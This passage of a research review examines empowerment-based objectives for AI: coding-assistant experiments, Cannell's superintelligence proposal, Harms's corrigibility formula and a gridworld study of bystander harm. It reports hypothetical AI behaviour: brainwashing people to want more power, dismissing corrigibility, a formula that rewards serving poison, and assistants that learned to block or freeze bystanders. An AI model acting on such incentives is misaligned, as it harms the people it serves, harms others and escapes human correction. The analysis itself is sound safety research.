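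I(next token; later text) = H(next token) − H(next token | later text) ≤ H(next token)

The subtracted entropy can't be negative, so the programmer's influence is at most the uncertainty about what they will type. If nearly everyone types `in` after `for price`, this uncertainty is close to 0 bits, so the programmer gives up almost no influence by letting the assistant type it.

The true entropy is unknown, so the method estimates it as −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token the programmer typed. The sum of these estimates over a stretch of text is −log₂ of the product in the table, so η is a limit in bits. With η = 4, the assistant may fill in text as long as the sum stays below 4 bits, which is the entropy of a choice among 16 equally likely continuations.

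The researchers call the estimate rough. It needs the model to predict this particular programmer well without knowing their purpose. It also uses the one observed token instead of an average over possible tokens. If 85% of programmers would make one choice at a given point and 15% another, the entropy is 0.61 bits, well over the allowance of 0.32. But in a program whose writer made the common choice, the estimate is only 0.23 bits, so the assistant learns to make that choice for everyone.

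The bound also only limits what a person loses when the assistant types the predictable part, and doesn't show that they have more influence afterwards. Unlike Myers and colleagues' reward, the text method never calculates how much influence a programmer has with the assistant's help.

A choice that is hard to predict is not necessarily important. In this setup accepted text stays in the program, so the later text always shows which token the programmer typed. The entropy subtracted when calculating influence is therefore zero, and influence equals uncertainty about the token. Whether to call a variable `k` or `idx` then counts as much as a choice between two algorithms, if both are equally hard to guess. The example of the parking bays at the coast has the same problem.

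### Simulated programmers

In the simulations, a language model, Gemma-3-27B, played the programmer on 554 competitive programming problems. In each round it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and then wrote up to ten tokens of its own, with at most 50 rounds per problem. The researchers used the new method to train three small models as assistants, and compared them with assistants trained to write a fixed number of tokens and with untrained ones. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, followed by the percentage of suggestions accepted.

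| Assistant | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop at the threshold | 17.6 / 67.0 | 17.8 / 63.0 | 17.0 / 65.9 |
| Trained to write the next 10 tokens | 6.2 / 26.8 | 10.1 / 36.7 | 10.1 / 46.1 |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0 / 23.1 | 8.6 / 29.9 | 8.8 / 38.1 |
| Untrained, cut off at 10 tokens | 6.4 / 64.9 | 9.0 / 58.2 | 6.2 / 53.0 |
| Untrained, no limit | 6.4 / 38.3 | 9.2 / 40.0 | 8.6 / 31.2 |

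The standard errors on the percentages of problems solved are under two points, so the lead is real. The fixed-length assistants learned from the same programs, so this is good evidence that choosing the stopping point by predictability works better than choosing it by length. The new method also led on a measure that gives a correct program less credit the more text the programmer had to read and write.

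With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, as the programmer, the method still solved the most problems, but by smaller margins. With Qwen3 8B as the assistant, it solved 21.8%, compared with 19.8% for the untrained assistant cut off at ten tokens, a difference within the noise. With all three models, that untrained assistant had a higher acceptance rate (53.7% against 31.7% in one case) but solved fewer problems, so acceptance rate is a poor measure of how much an assistant helps.

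The original abstract gave an average gain of 192% over a fixed-length baseline. The average gain over the 20-token baseline, calculated from the paper's results, is about 117% with Gemma as the programmer and 98% with Llama, and only one of the six pairings comes near 192%. The abstract of the 2026 conference version omits the figure.

Two features of the design limit what the simulations can show about people. The "human" text used for training came from the model that played the programmer, so the assistants had practised on the style of the partner they would help. The simulations also had no programmer working alone for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of the lead comes from helping and how much from avoiding the harm of bad suggestions.

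### Eighteen real ones

The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each got one of two Python problems, such as moving a player around a grid with lava squares, and worked on it for up to 25 minutes without help. They then spent up to 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants, in random order. One was a Llama model trained with η = 4, and the other was the same model without this training, with suggestions capped at 20 tokens. The researchers had chosen these two based on a pilot study.

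| | Trained with η = 4 | Untrained, capped |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would enjoy the trained assistant more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 is the probability that at least 14 would pick it if everyone chose at random. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles it to 0.03. Eleven found the trained assistant's suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Seventeen said they had to delete its work less often.

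The deletion figures look less favourable when suggestion length is taken into account. If accepted suggestions were about as long as the average suggestion, people deleted 22% of what they had accepted from the trained assistant and 16% of what they had accepted from the other assistant. People may have deleted fewer of the trained assistant's characters mostly because it wrote less.

Real programmers also ignored more than nine suggestions in ten, whereas the simulated one had accepted two thirds. The simulated programmer was instructed to accept any suggestion that helped and introduced no bugs, even a minor one. The people in the study had no such instruction.

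### Control or convenience

The 2026 version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* interprets these results as showing that people like an assistant that does the easy parts and leaves them the interesting work. That may be right, but the study could hardly have tested it. Participants could have spent 25 minutes on the problem before an assistant appeared, and made most of their choices about how to solve it by then. The problems specified the required output completely, and the study measured only how much participants liked the assistant and how they accepted and deleted its suggestions. The paper reports no success rate for participants, which would at least have shown whether the better-liked assistant let them get more done in the time.

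A system with no empowerment objective can also make fewer suggestions that users accept more often. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes how the code editor Cursor's model was trained on users' responses. In the paper's simplified version, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for making no suggestion, so a suggestion has a positive expected reward only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The corresponding figures in the study of 18 people were 38% and 31%. The comparisons differ, but the pattern is the same, even though Cursor's reward doesn't depend on who makes the decisions.

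According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company originally optimised its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, but then realised that this could favour a high volume of short, simple suggestions. It now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code.

Convenience gives people some control, because a programmer who spends less time dismissing bad suggestions can get more done. But participants could write any program they liked with either assistant, and they could reject any suggestion with one key. On this evidence, the trained assistant was more convenient, but whether it left people more control over the program remains untested.

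The key for refusing a suggestion matters more than the threshold, because a suggestion in the editor changes nothing until the programmer accepts it. The researchers suggest extending the method to assistants that take an action automatically when the person would predictably have taken it. Suppose a car worked this way with a threshold of 0.80, and its passenger asked to go to work on nine mornings out of ten. The car would set off for work without being asked, and on the tenth morning a passenger who needed the clinic would have to notice and object. Without the step of accepting a suggestion, predicting what someone will do and acting on it comes very close to inferring what they want. The prompt in the coding experiments includes an instruction to infer what the human wants next.

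### When the user becomes easier to predict

A suggestion can change what people write even though they are free to ignore it. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020), 109 people each wrote captions for 12 photographs on a phone keyboard that always showed three suggested words, never showed any, or showed them only when its model was confident. Captions written without suggestions contained an average of 6.7 words that the keyboard would not have suggested, compared with 5.6 with constant suggestions and 5.8 with confident ones only. Showing only confident suggestions most resembles the coding method, and it removed only a small part of the effect.

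They conjecture that writers sometimes accepted a suggested word instead of a more specific one, such as "man" instead of "hitter". Suggestions may also have sometimes led them to skip a word, writing "tennis court" instead of "green tennis court". When asked which keyboard had been most helpful, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times, the one with confident suggestions 101 times and the one with no suggestions 20 times. They preferred the keyboard that made their writing most predictable, which is a reason for caution about the 14 out of 18.

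These were one-sentence captions, and Arnold and colleagues warn against assuming that commercial systems have effects of the same size. Longer suggestions seem to have a stronger effect, since Arnold (2020) reports that suggested phrases made writing more predictable than suggested words did. For code, the evidence is only correlational. *code_transformed* (2025) found that names in public code on GitHub increasingly follow the style that language models tend to use, for example by joining words with underscores.

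If programmers do drift this way, the threshold rule would leave them fewer decisions. In the shop example, the suggestion stopped before `if` because that token had a probability of only 0.45. If programmers used to the assistant's habits wrote `if` there 95% of the time, and the assistant's maker retrained it on their code, the product would be 0.83 and the assistant would write the `if` as well. The next round of training text would then contain even less unusual code. None of these studies tested this inference. Arnold and colleagues observed people for only about half an hour, and a drift in naming style matters little to programmers. The inference matters only if the same drift reaches choices with consequences, such as what a program checks for.

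Nothing in the training method would counter this drift. An assistant trained on Myers and colleagues' reward would have some reason to keep its user from becoming predictable, but the text method lets the assistant write more when the user is predictable.

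## Empowerment as the whole aim of a superintelligence: the proposal and the objections

The kitchen and coding assistants had narrow jobs. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a 2022 essay by Jacob Cannell on the forum LessWrong, proposes a similar aim for an AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. Cannell claims that a safe AI "does not need to learn a detailed accurate model of our values" and only has to empower us.

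### One set of means for almost any end

The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals want much the same means. A person who wants to cure a disease and a person who wants to build a model railway both do better with more money, knowledge, health and time. Turner and colleagues' theorems about POWER are one formal version of this claim. Writers on AI safety usually treat it as bad news, because it implies that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to gather power in ways that harm people. Cannell applies it to people instead. If people need the same means for all their long-term goals, an AI can serve those goals by securing the means for them, without knowing what the goals are.

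Cannell supports this with an argument about evolution. Evolution selects for reproduction, but a newborn's brain can't plan for something about 30 years away. So people evolved drives with earlier rewards, and he thinks curiosity, social status and much of what people call fun are rough approximations of a drive for empowerment. He allows exceptions, mainly for sexual attraction and for love and altruism toward family and allies.

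In the comments he puts the claim as a formula. Let wₜ be the state of the world at time t, V the person's true and unknown values, and P a measure of their power. Then, for a wide class of values,

the plan that maximises Σₜ γᵗ P(wₜ) ≈ the plan that maximises Σₜ γᵗ V(wₜ), as γ → 1.

He adds that such an AI would be little harder to build than a selfish one. An AI that pursues its own empowerment must already predict the future, find itself in the prediction and estimate its options. The altruistic version applies the same estimate to other people. He cites an early experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues that did this in a small grid. Their assistant opened a door for another agent without knowing what that agent wanted. It also moved aside to let the agent enter a tunnel with a large reward at the end, but only if it looked far enough ahead. Otherwise it blocked the tunnel, because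 a tunnel offers few options.

Instrumental convergence doesn't fully support the formula. Cannell himself says that the plans of agents with different goals look alike at first and diverge later. The agents all gather means first, but how they use them depends on their values. Suppose a person's savings grow by 3% a year and their enjoyment is proportional to the amount they spend. With γ = 0.95 per year, waiting a year multiplies the value of the money by 0.95 × 1.03 = 0.98, so they should spend it now. With γ = 0.99 the factor is 1.02, so they should wait, and the same is true every year after that. The result is weaker if they enjoy each extra pound less than the one before, as people usually do. But as γ gets closer to 1, power becomes a better proxy for values, and the plan also waits longer to use that power for what the person values.

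### Fun, company and pain

In the comments on Cannell's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that people want to have fun, and not to suffer, for its own sake. He sees two ways to read Cannell's claim about status and fun. People may be born wanting empowerment and learn that status helps them get it, or they may be born wanting status because it tended to bring empowerment as humans evolved. Cannell replies that he mostly means the second. But then people want status or fun for its own sake, whatever the origin of the desire, and an AI that supplies only empowerment can leave that desire unmet. Such an AI would relieve a person's pain only if the pain stopped them from doing things, and would value their friends only as far as the friends were useful.

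Cannell's fallback is to combine the two approaches, using a learned model of human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. He says this is why the title includes "almost". The design is sensible, but like the combination Du and colleagues suggested for their copilot, it still requires the AI to infer what people want. He expects short-term wants to be easier to model. That may be true of wanting a good meal, but people want company and freedom from pain throughout their lives, so those wants aren't purely short-term.

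Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, adds that this AI would have a reason to change the person, because people spend their power on the things they care about. Its ideal client would want only power. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that could spend Monday either gathering resources to hand over on Tuesday or brainwashing the person to be more power-hungry, so that they gather more themselves from Tuesday on. Channel capacity at a single moment doesn't reward the brainwashing, because it doesn't depend on what the person wants. Cannell's formula does reward it, because it adds up power over the whole future, and a person who cares only about power keeps more of it.

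Cannell replies that an AI smarter than people would create wealth faster by itself than by brainwashing someone into creating it. This covers earning but not spending, since a person who gives their money away lowers the total no matter who earned it. He also replies that the AI must preserve the person's identity, or the empowerment would no longer be theirs. Steiner answers that a maximiser would treat identity as a constraint and look for the most power-hungry version of the person that still passed as the original. Cannell partly agrees, writing that without a way to preserve identity, the AI would want us to "constantly sacrifice for the long term".

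### Choosing to have fewer options

A copilot that hovers to stop its pilot from landing is a mild example of the problem with commitments. Stephen Zhao considered a research project on human empowerment but dropped the idea partly because of this problem. His harder cases are tourists who shut themselves in a submarine, protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree, and a person who wants to die.

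Cannell thinks most such choices convert one kind of empowerment into another. The submarine trip costs money but brings knowledge and a story to tell friends. He also counts a commitment never to use an addictive drug as a gain, because addiction would take away more options than the promise does. This account covers promises that protect the promiser's own future, but not the choice of a protester who accepts a worse future for the sake of the tree.

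The commenter JenniferRM asks what the AI would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, she decided to end her life. Cannell answers that an AI pursuing only her empowerment would not want her to. He considers this a point in the proposal's favour, because he thinks any AI that did what people would want on full reflection would prevent suicide. His main example is Bob, a contented man who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray gives him a brain tumour. Before the tumour, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene, and afterwards he would probably accept a cure.

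This is convincing for Bob, because an illness caused the wish and a cure would remove it. It's much less convincing for someone who has considered the decision for a long time and turns down every offer of help. Another commenter points out that several countries allow euthanasia. JenniferRM also notes that an AI with this objective would resist every reduction in a person's power, and death is only the largest. Cannell concedes in a later comment that his convergence claim doesn't hold for suicidal agents. He suggests that an AI serving all of humanity might accept some suicides because they would barely lower humanity's total empowerment, but the AI would then be permitting the choice only because one person adds so little to that total.

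### What a person can do and what they will do

People put fences at the top of stairs, restrict dangerous drugs and design sockets that hide live wires, all of which remove options. When another critic raised these examples, Cannell answered that death and disability remove far more. The critic replied that a perfectly rational person wouldn't fall down the stairs, so the fence helps only in a model that includes human mistakes. The critic added that modelling mistakes involves most of the difficulty of the alignment problem. Cannell denied that such a model is necessary, arguing that the AI should use its own knowledge of what stairs do instead of a child's.

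A small calculation shows why this reply fails. Suppose the AI knows that a child at the top of the stairs can either stay back, which leaves 10 bits of later options, or step off, which leaves none. Empowerment is a maximum over everything the child could do, and without the fence the child could still stay back. Removing an action, as the fence does, can never raise that maximum, so the fence doesn't increase empowerment however well the AI understands stairs. It helps only if the AI averages over what the child is likely to do, which requires a model of human error. If there is a one in ten chance that the child steps off, the expected later options are 9 bits without the fence and 10 with it.

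Cannell's own essay contains a similar case. Anyone could take control of billions in cryptocurrency today by typing the right string of characters, but nobody can work out the string. Plain channel capacity still counts the money as practically theirs. He concludes that an AI needs a realistic model of what an agent can compute, and that any powerful AI will have to solve this problem anyway. But a selfish AI has to model only its own limits, while an AI that empowers people needs a model of their bounded rationality, including which strings a person can't work out and which stairs a child won't notice.

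### Who counts

An AI that maximises humanity's empowerment also needs a test for who belongs to humanity. Cannell proposes that it recognise agents in general, and points to a definition of an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. He accepts that this may include animals, aliens and even abstract agents. Byrnes had no idea how someone would spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle as much as possible. He doubts that everyday examples of people helping people would teach an AI a concept that still works in strange futures.

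The test matters most when the AI considers large changes to people. Cannell expects an altruistic AI to favour uploading, which means moving a person's mind into a computer, and finds it plausible that it would want a smaller biological population. This would be something like a mass migration if uploads are people, but otherwise the AI would be reducing humanity while its score kept rising. JenniferRM isn't sure that uploads would count fully, so she opposes irreversible steps until that is settled. Cannell calls agents relatively easy to recognise, yet elsewhere says that keeping track of the same agents over time seems like much of the challenge. The second view looks right, and a better formula for power wouldn't help, because any such formula takes the list of people as given.

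Training could also shorten the list of people whose empowerment an AI counts. Byrnes observes that a person who feels bad about someone else's helplessness can end that feeling by helping them, avoiding thinking about them, or no longer seeing them as someone who matters. He doesn't know how to train an AI that would reliably choose to help.

### A slightly wrong measure

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop working once people or AIs try hard to raise it. Cannell replies that empowerment is unusually safe from this problem because, by construction, nearly all reasonable goals converge on it. He adds that a bad approximation of empowerment would hamper a selfish AI just as much as an altruistic one.

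An AI that overestimates its own power finds out when its plans fail, but if it overestimates a person's power, the person's plans fail and the AI's score may not change. One commenter imagines an AI that puts a human in front of a box that encrypts whatever they do and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. Like the car with the scrambled destinations, the box turns every action into a different future without the human knowing which leads where, so the channel capacity is enormous. A sensible person would prefer to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo, so an AI that respected the person's wishes would score lower than the box. Counting only what the person can foresee would fix this case, but that again requires the model of human limits.

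Mistakes like this would matter less if people could correct the AI. Cannell thinks corrigibility is useful only if an AI starts out with the wrong goal, and that human empowerment may already be the right one. He also says that altruistic and selfish AIs would behave alike early on, so it would be very hard to tell them apart by their behaviour. He relies on tests in simulated worlds and tools for reading an AI's internal workings. If those miss the difference, his design gives people no other way to correct the AI.

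### Power to correct the AI, and getting what one wants

In *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024), the introduction to a series of essays, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes building AI with corrigibility as its only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) sets out a research plan for doing this with large general-purpose models. The AI's overriding objective is to empower its "principal", the person or group it answers to, to guide, correct and control it. This has to be its only goal because an AI that also had to cure cancer would have a reason to resist any correction that would delay the cure.

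So the AI protects one particular kind of power, the principal's ability to correct it. Potham and Harms illustrate this with short cases, labeled corrigible or not, that are intended as guidance for a language model. In one, the AI finds the refrigerator door open. Whether the principal wants it closed doesn't matter in itself, because getting what they want doesn't change how well they can correct the AI. The AI instead considers which mistake they could undo. If it closes the door and they wanted it open, they can reopen it later, which would still waste the electricity and warm the food. If it leaves the door open and that was an accident, the food may spoil for good. So the AI closes the door and tells them.

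Potham and Harms argue that an AI like this would follow even instructions unrelated to correction, such as a request for pictures of cats, because spoken instructions are part of the power to correct and ignoring even one would weaken it. The AI doesn't buy groceries for a principal who has run short, though it may suggest a trip to the shop. In another case, its task is to make money, and it discovers a cheap treatment for stomach ulcers. It doesn't mention the treatment because it can't see a way to make money from it and doesn't care about the humanitarian value. Cannell's AI would presumably have published the treatment at once, since ill people can do less.

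The narrower aim avoids several of the objections to Cannell. Its designers have to define only the principal, not all of humanity, and people can seek fun and company for themselves. But how ethically the AI acts then depends on who the principal is. In one case that Potham and Harms label corrigible, the principal orders the AI to kill a burglar. The AI suggests disabling him instead, but obeys when the principal insists. *0. CAST* warns that a corrigible AI is extremely vulnerable to misuse and that a superintelligent one must answer only to wise representatives. Nobody has shown that training can produce such an AI, since the 2025 paper proposes experiments but reports none.

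### Harms's formula and what was wrong with it

In the same series Harms tried to write down the power that a corrigible AI should protect:

power = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

Here v is a set of wants, which gives every outcome a score. The formula draws v and a second set, v′, at random from a fixed distribution that favours simple wants. The outcome d is what happens when the person acts on v while everything else, including the AI, responds as if their wants were v′. The outcome d′ is what happens when the person acts on v′ and everything else still responds to v′. The formula scores both outcomes by v, so power is the difference in score when the person's *actions* express their wants.

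In Harms's example, a queen named Alice scores pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other dish 15% of the time, her dinner is worth 44.5 on average. The subtracted term here is the plain average of the three scores, 13.3, which leaves a power of about 31. If the servants always bring what she orders, her power rises to about 57. If they instead read her body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, she eats pizza every night and her power is 0. The formula captures the distinction in the refrigerator case, since Alice gets what she wants but cannot change what she gets.

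He drew the wants from a fixed distribution so that the AI would gain nothing by making some wants more common. But the formula still did not penalise brainwashing, so he multiplied the AI's contribution to power by a second factor, the similarity between the person's likely values with the AI acting and with it doing nothing. He recognised that this factor was crude, since it would discourage an AI from teaching someone philosophy or defending them against manipulation by others.

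The worst defect came from the subtraction in the formula, and Harms described it in November 2025, about 17 months after the formula was published. The AI can raise its score by making the subtracted term as low as possible. An AI that can tell both what Alice really wants and what her order expresses would bring what she ordered when the two differ, and do something almost anyone would hate when they match.

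Suppose each of the three dishes has a random score between −100 and 100, and a poison scores −100 whatever Alice wants. An obedient AI scores about 50 in the formula's first term, the average score of the best of three dishes, and about 0 in the second, for a power of 50. Now consider an AI that serves poison whenever the order and the wants match. They almost never match in the first term, because the formula draws them separately, so this AI still scores about 50 there. It scores −100 in the second term, for a power of 150. In a real kitchen the order and the wants nearly always match, so Alice gets the poison. If a superintelligence replaces the servants, the same incentive applies to the whole world. Harms has added a note to his introduction that the formalism "failed catastrophically".

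Harms considered deleting the subtracted term, but the AI would then have a reason to gather power while an instruction was ambiguous, because most things people might want are easier to get with more power. He abandoned the formula but kept it as a cautionary tale. It is also good evidence for the worry about slightly wrong measures. He had warned readers not to trust his mathematics, and he says none of the researchers who read it seemed to notice the problem.

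Potham and Harms suggest that a nearly corrigible AI would help its principal make it more corrigible, and so gradually become fully corrigible. This hope doesn't depend on the formula, but Harms has also become less confident in it. He now thinks it makes the work look easier than it is, because a small change in an AI's software may greatly change how corrigible it is, and the remaining flaws may stop showing up in tests long before they are gone.

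### When people choose to give power away

The two proposals differ most clearly over a person who wants less power. Suppose someone gets drunk every Friday, which leaves them less able to act that evening and perhaps less healthy later. An AI that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to stop them, and Cannell expects that such an AI could easily steer people towards greater empowerment with some clever words. In Potham and Harms's version of the case, the AI considers secretly drugging the principal to remove the craving, and predicts that they would be glad afterwards. It rejects the idea because that might shift power from the principal to itself. Instead, it suggests that they stop, openly offers the drug, and accepts their refusal.

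The corrigible AI also shuts down without protest when the principal tells it to. Cannell's AI might hand over control too, and he thinks it plausible that the AI would eventually give all its computing power to people and see no further reason to exist. But it would do so because it estimated that people were better off without it.

Giving away the power to correct the AI is harder. In one of Potham and Harms's cases, a principal tells the AI to accept a friend, Harry, as a second principal. The AI warns that this seems a very bad idea by its own values, checks that the principal is sure, and obeys. In another, some members of a group tell the AI to stop listening to another member. It refuses unless there is a consensus, because the excluded member would consider this a mistake and the AI would no longer want to be corrected about it.

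A single principal might tell the AI to obey a company from now on and never listen to them again. There is nobody to disagree, so the consensus is complete, and the case of Harry suggests that the AI should warn the principal and then obey. But if the principal regrets the order a year later, they will be where the excluded member would have been, unable to fix the mistake because the AI no longer listens to them. Suicide raises the same difficulty. Potham and Harms count the principal's death among the worst outcomes because a dead principal can't correct anything. A corrigible AI can let people give up almost any other power, but when they give up the power to correct it, its goal gives it reasons both to obey and to refuse.

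## What helping one person does to another person's options

The assistants in the lander and kitchen experiments each had a single partner, but an assistant in a home or a hospital ward would also affect people it doesn't serve. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), later retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studies this effect by placing an assistant, the user it helps, and a bystander in a small grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal, and neither reward depends on the other, so any harm to the bystander comes from the way the assistant helps and not from a conflict between their goals.

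### Defining the loss

Disempowerment, in this study, is a fall in the information that the bystander's actions carry about later states. Let E_B(π) be that information when the assistant follows policy π. The loss caused by a trained assistant with policy π_A is

D = E_B(π_ref) − E_B(π_A)

where π_ref is a reference policy, such as an assistant that acts at random. If D is positive, the bystander has less influence than they would have had with the reference assistant. Yang and colleagues prove that this happens when the trained assistant systematically chooses actions that raise the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. That is close to true by definition, so the more interesting question is whether ordinary training produces such an assistant.

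To score a state, their program has a person take each possible first action equally often, then moves everyone at random for the remaining steps and records where the person ends up. The score is the mutual information between the first action and the final position. This avoids one problem with effective empowerment, since the score still counts the other places that a person who always goes home could go. But the assistant also moves at random, so the score measures how much the walls and boxes restrict the person's movement, not whether the assistant would move a box if the person asked.

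### One layout, step by step

In the study's first layout, the assistant frees a trapped user by pushing a box into a narrow hallway, which shuts the bystander in. A simplified version, invented for this report, is small enough to work out by hand.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | wall | empty | wall | wall | wall | wall |
| Middle | user | assistant | box | empty | bystander | empty |
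| Bottom | wall | empty | empty | empty | wall | wall |

The middle cells, 5 and 6, are the hallway, and its only exit is through cell 4. People move one cell at a time and can't move boxes or pass through the assistant. For simplicity, suppose that the user and the bystander can pass each other and that the assistant stands still after its move. A person's score is log₂ of the number of cells they can reach within three steps.

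At the start the user can't leave the corner, so their score is 0 bits. The bystander can reach five cells, so their score is 2.32 bits. The assistant has four possible moves.

| Assistant's move | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| Right, pushing the box into the exit | 2.32 | 1 | 3.32 |
| Up, out of the way | 2 | 2.32 | 4.32 |
| Down, out of the way | 1.58 | 2.32 | 3.91 |

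Pushing the box gives the user the highest score, one cell more than stepping up, because an assistant that steps up occupies the top cell itself. An assistant that maximises the user's score therefore pushes the box, which leaves the bystander with the two cells of the hallway. If the user then walks to the bottom cell 3, they can reach six cells. Pulling the box back would cut that to five, so an assistant that considers one move at a time leaves the box in the exit.

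Looking further ahead helps in this case. With a horizon of six steps, stepping up gives the user seven cells and pushing the box gives six, because the user could use the hallway too. But if cells 5 and 6 were the bystander's private room, which the user can't enter, the two moves would tie at six cells however long the horizon. A longer horizon protects the bystander only when the user would benefit from the same route.

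In the study's layout, the user would have gained just as much if the assistant had moved aside, but the trained assistant pushed the box into the hallway and never pulled it back.

### What the assistant could do, and how often it did harm

Yang and colleagues built four such layouts by hand and gave the assistant different abilities in each.

| Assistant's abilities | Result |
|---|---|
| Walks, and pushes or pulls boxes next to it | blocked the hallway and left it blocked |
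| Walks and pushes, but can't pull | helped the user less, and harmed the bystander about as much |
| Has no body, and can move any box one cell | still disempowered the bystander |
| As above, and can freeze the bystander for four steps | learned to freeze the bystander more and more often |

In each layout, assistants were trained with four goal-agnostic objectives, which rewarded the user's empowerment or choice in some form. The bystander was worse off in every layout under every objective, and each effect was statistically significant. The second row is evidence against removing an ability as a precaution, since doing so reduced the help to the user without much reducing the harm to the bystander.

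Nobody rewarded the assistant for freezing anyone. It learned to do so from the user's empowerment alone, and the more it froze the bystander, the higher the user's empowerment rose. A plausible reason is that an unpredictable neighbour reduces one's own control. Shah and colleagues build this into their calculation for groups of agents by treating each agent's actions as a signal and everyone else's as noise. In the simplest case, an agent's empowerment is

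½ log₂(1 + signal / (sensor noise + interference from others)).

With a signal of 15 and sensor noise of 1, the agent has 2 bits of empowerment if nobody interferes. If a neighbour adds interference of 4, it has 1 bit. An assistant that tries to raise only this agent's empowerment can restore the lost bit by stopping the neighbour from moving. Here, restricting the neighbour directly raises the agent's score, whereas the harm to the bystander in the blocked hallway is a by-product.

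To check whether the harm depended on where the goals were, Yang and colleagues generated 110 variations of the first layout, moving the key and goal but keeping the walls, boxes and starting positions the same. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, or 96%. The four exceptions all had the goal in the hallway, where the assistant couldn't push the box into the bystander's way. The harm persisted when the two people had different goals.

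The result holds across different goals, but this is much weaker evidence about other surroundings. The harm requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one figure can pass through at a time. The revised paper also describes a program that places walls at random. It keeps only layouts where boxes trap the user at the start and the bystander can still reach their goal, so the bystander has something to lose. According to the revised abstract, 27–96% of generated environments showed disempowerment, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a range of 27–56% for an assistant that maximises one person's empowerment. Neither range estimates how often this would happen in real homes, because the share depends on which layouts the program generates.

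### Adding the bystander to the objective

One fix is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment, which Tessa van der Heiden and colleagues proposed in 2020 to help agents coordinate. In the simplified layout, the sum is highest when the assistant moves up, because the bystander keeps all five cells and the user gets four instead of five.

The trained assistants showed the same pattern. In about half of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment 2.08% above its level with a random assistant. In the rest, the bystander's empowerment was 0.59% below that level, which was not a significant difference. (The main text and the appendix differ on which group was slightly larger.) The bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the assistant that served only the user, and the user's reward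 was significantly lower.

Yang and colleagues had expected the joint objective to do worse for the bystander and better for the user than it did. An earlier conference abstract by Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, claims that such extensions let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The November paper instead reports that the joint objective reduces the harm but leaves the user worse off.

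In the original layout, both people still did significantly better with the joint assistant than with a random one, so the user lost part of the benefit of having an assistant but wasn't worse off than without help. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that accepts this loss may be better aligned with wider social values, though someone who bought the assistant for their own use might disagree.

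Although these layouts don't show it, a plain sum would also rank an arrangement that gives the user 5 bits and the bystander 0 above one that gives each of them 2. Heitzig and Potham try to avoid this with an aggregate designed to be fair across people. Any such total requires the assistant to know what each bystander can do, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

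### Would a reachability measure have noticed?

Yang and colleagues argue that measures of reachability miss this kind of harm, since a place can still count as reachable only because somebody else might open the way. Whether they are right depends on whose actions the measure counts.

Relative reachability, as Krakovna and colleagues define it, counts only outcomes the assistant itself could bring about. In the simplified layout, an assistant that can pull boxes could undo the push at any time, so it receives almost no penalty for pushing, like the driverless car that locked its passenger in.

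If the assistant can only push, it can't clear the exit, because it would have to push the box from the hallway and the box blocks the way there. Every state with the bystander outside is then permanently unreachable, so relative reachability does penalise blocking the exit. The claim therefore holds for harm that the assistant could reverse but chooses not to, and not for harm it can't reverse.

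Counting what the person can reach given how the AI actually behaves, the same fix as for the driverless car, detects both cases. If the assistant leaves the box where it is, the bystander's reachable cells fall from five to two. Under *Be Considerate*, the loss would also lower the agent's reward if that reward included the bystander's expected future return, since someone who can't leave a hallway will miss most of their goals.

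Even the corrected measure can miss a loss of influence. Suppose the driverless car stops taking requests and drives a fixed round of home, work, the clinic and the coast, with its doors locked throughout. The passenger will reach all four places whatever they do, so each has an undiscounted reachability of 1, the same as in an obedient car. But the passenger's requests carry no information about where the car will be when, so their empowerment is 0 bits. This supports Yang and colleagues' choice of information over reachability. If the doors opened at each stop, the passenger could get out at the clinic, and their empowerment would be above 0 bits as long as it was calculated over a period long enough to cover the whole round.

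### The people and the reference policy

Programs played both people. In the first version of the study, Yang and colleagues trained the user and the bystander alongside an assistant that acted randomly, then kept their behaviour fixed while training the real assistant. In the revised version, both people follow a standard path-planning method. Neither can complain, ask the assistant to move the box or ask the other person for help, as real people in a shared hallway would, so the study probably exaggerates how long the harm would last. The assistant would still have the same incentive, though, and complaining would protect people only if the assistant responded.

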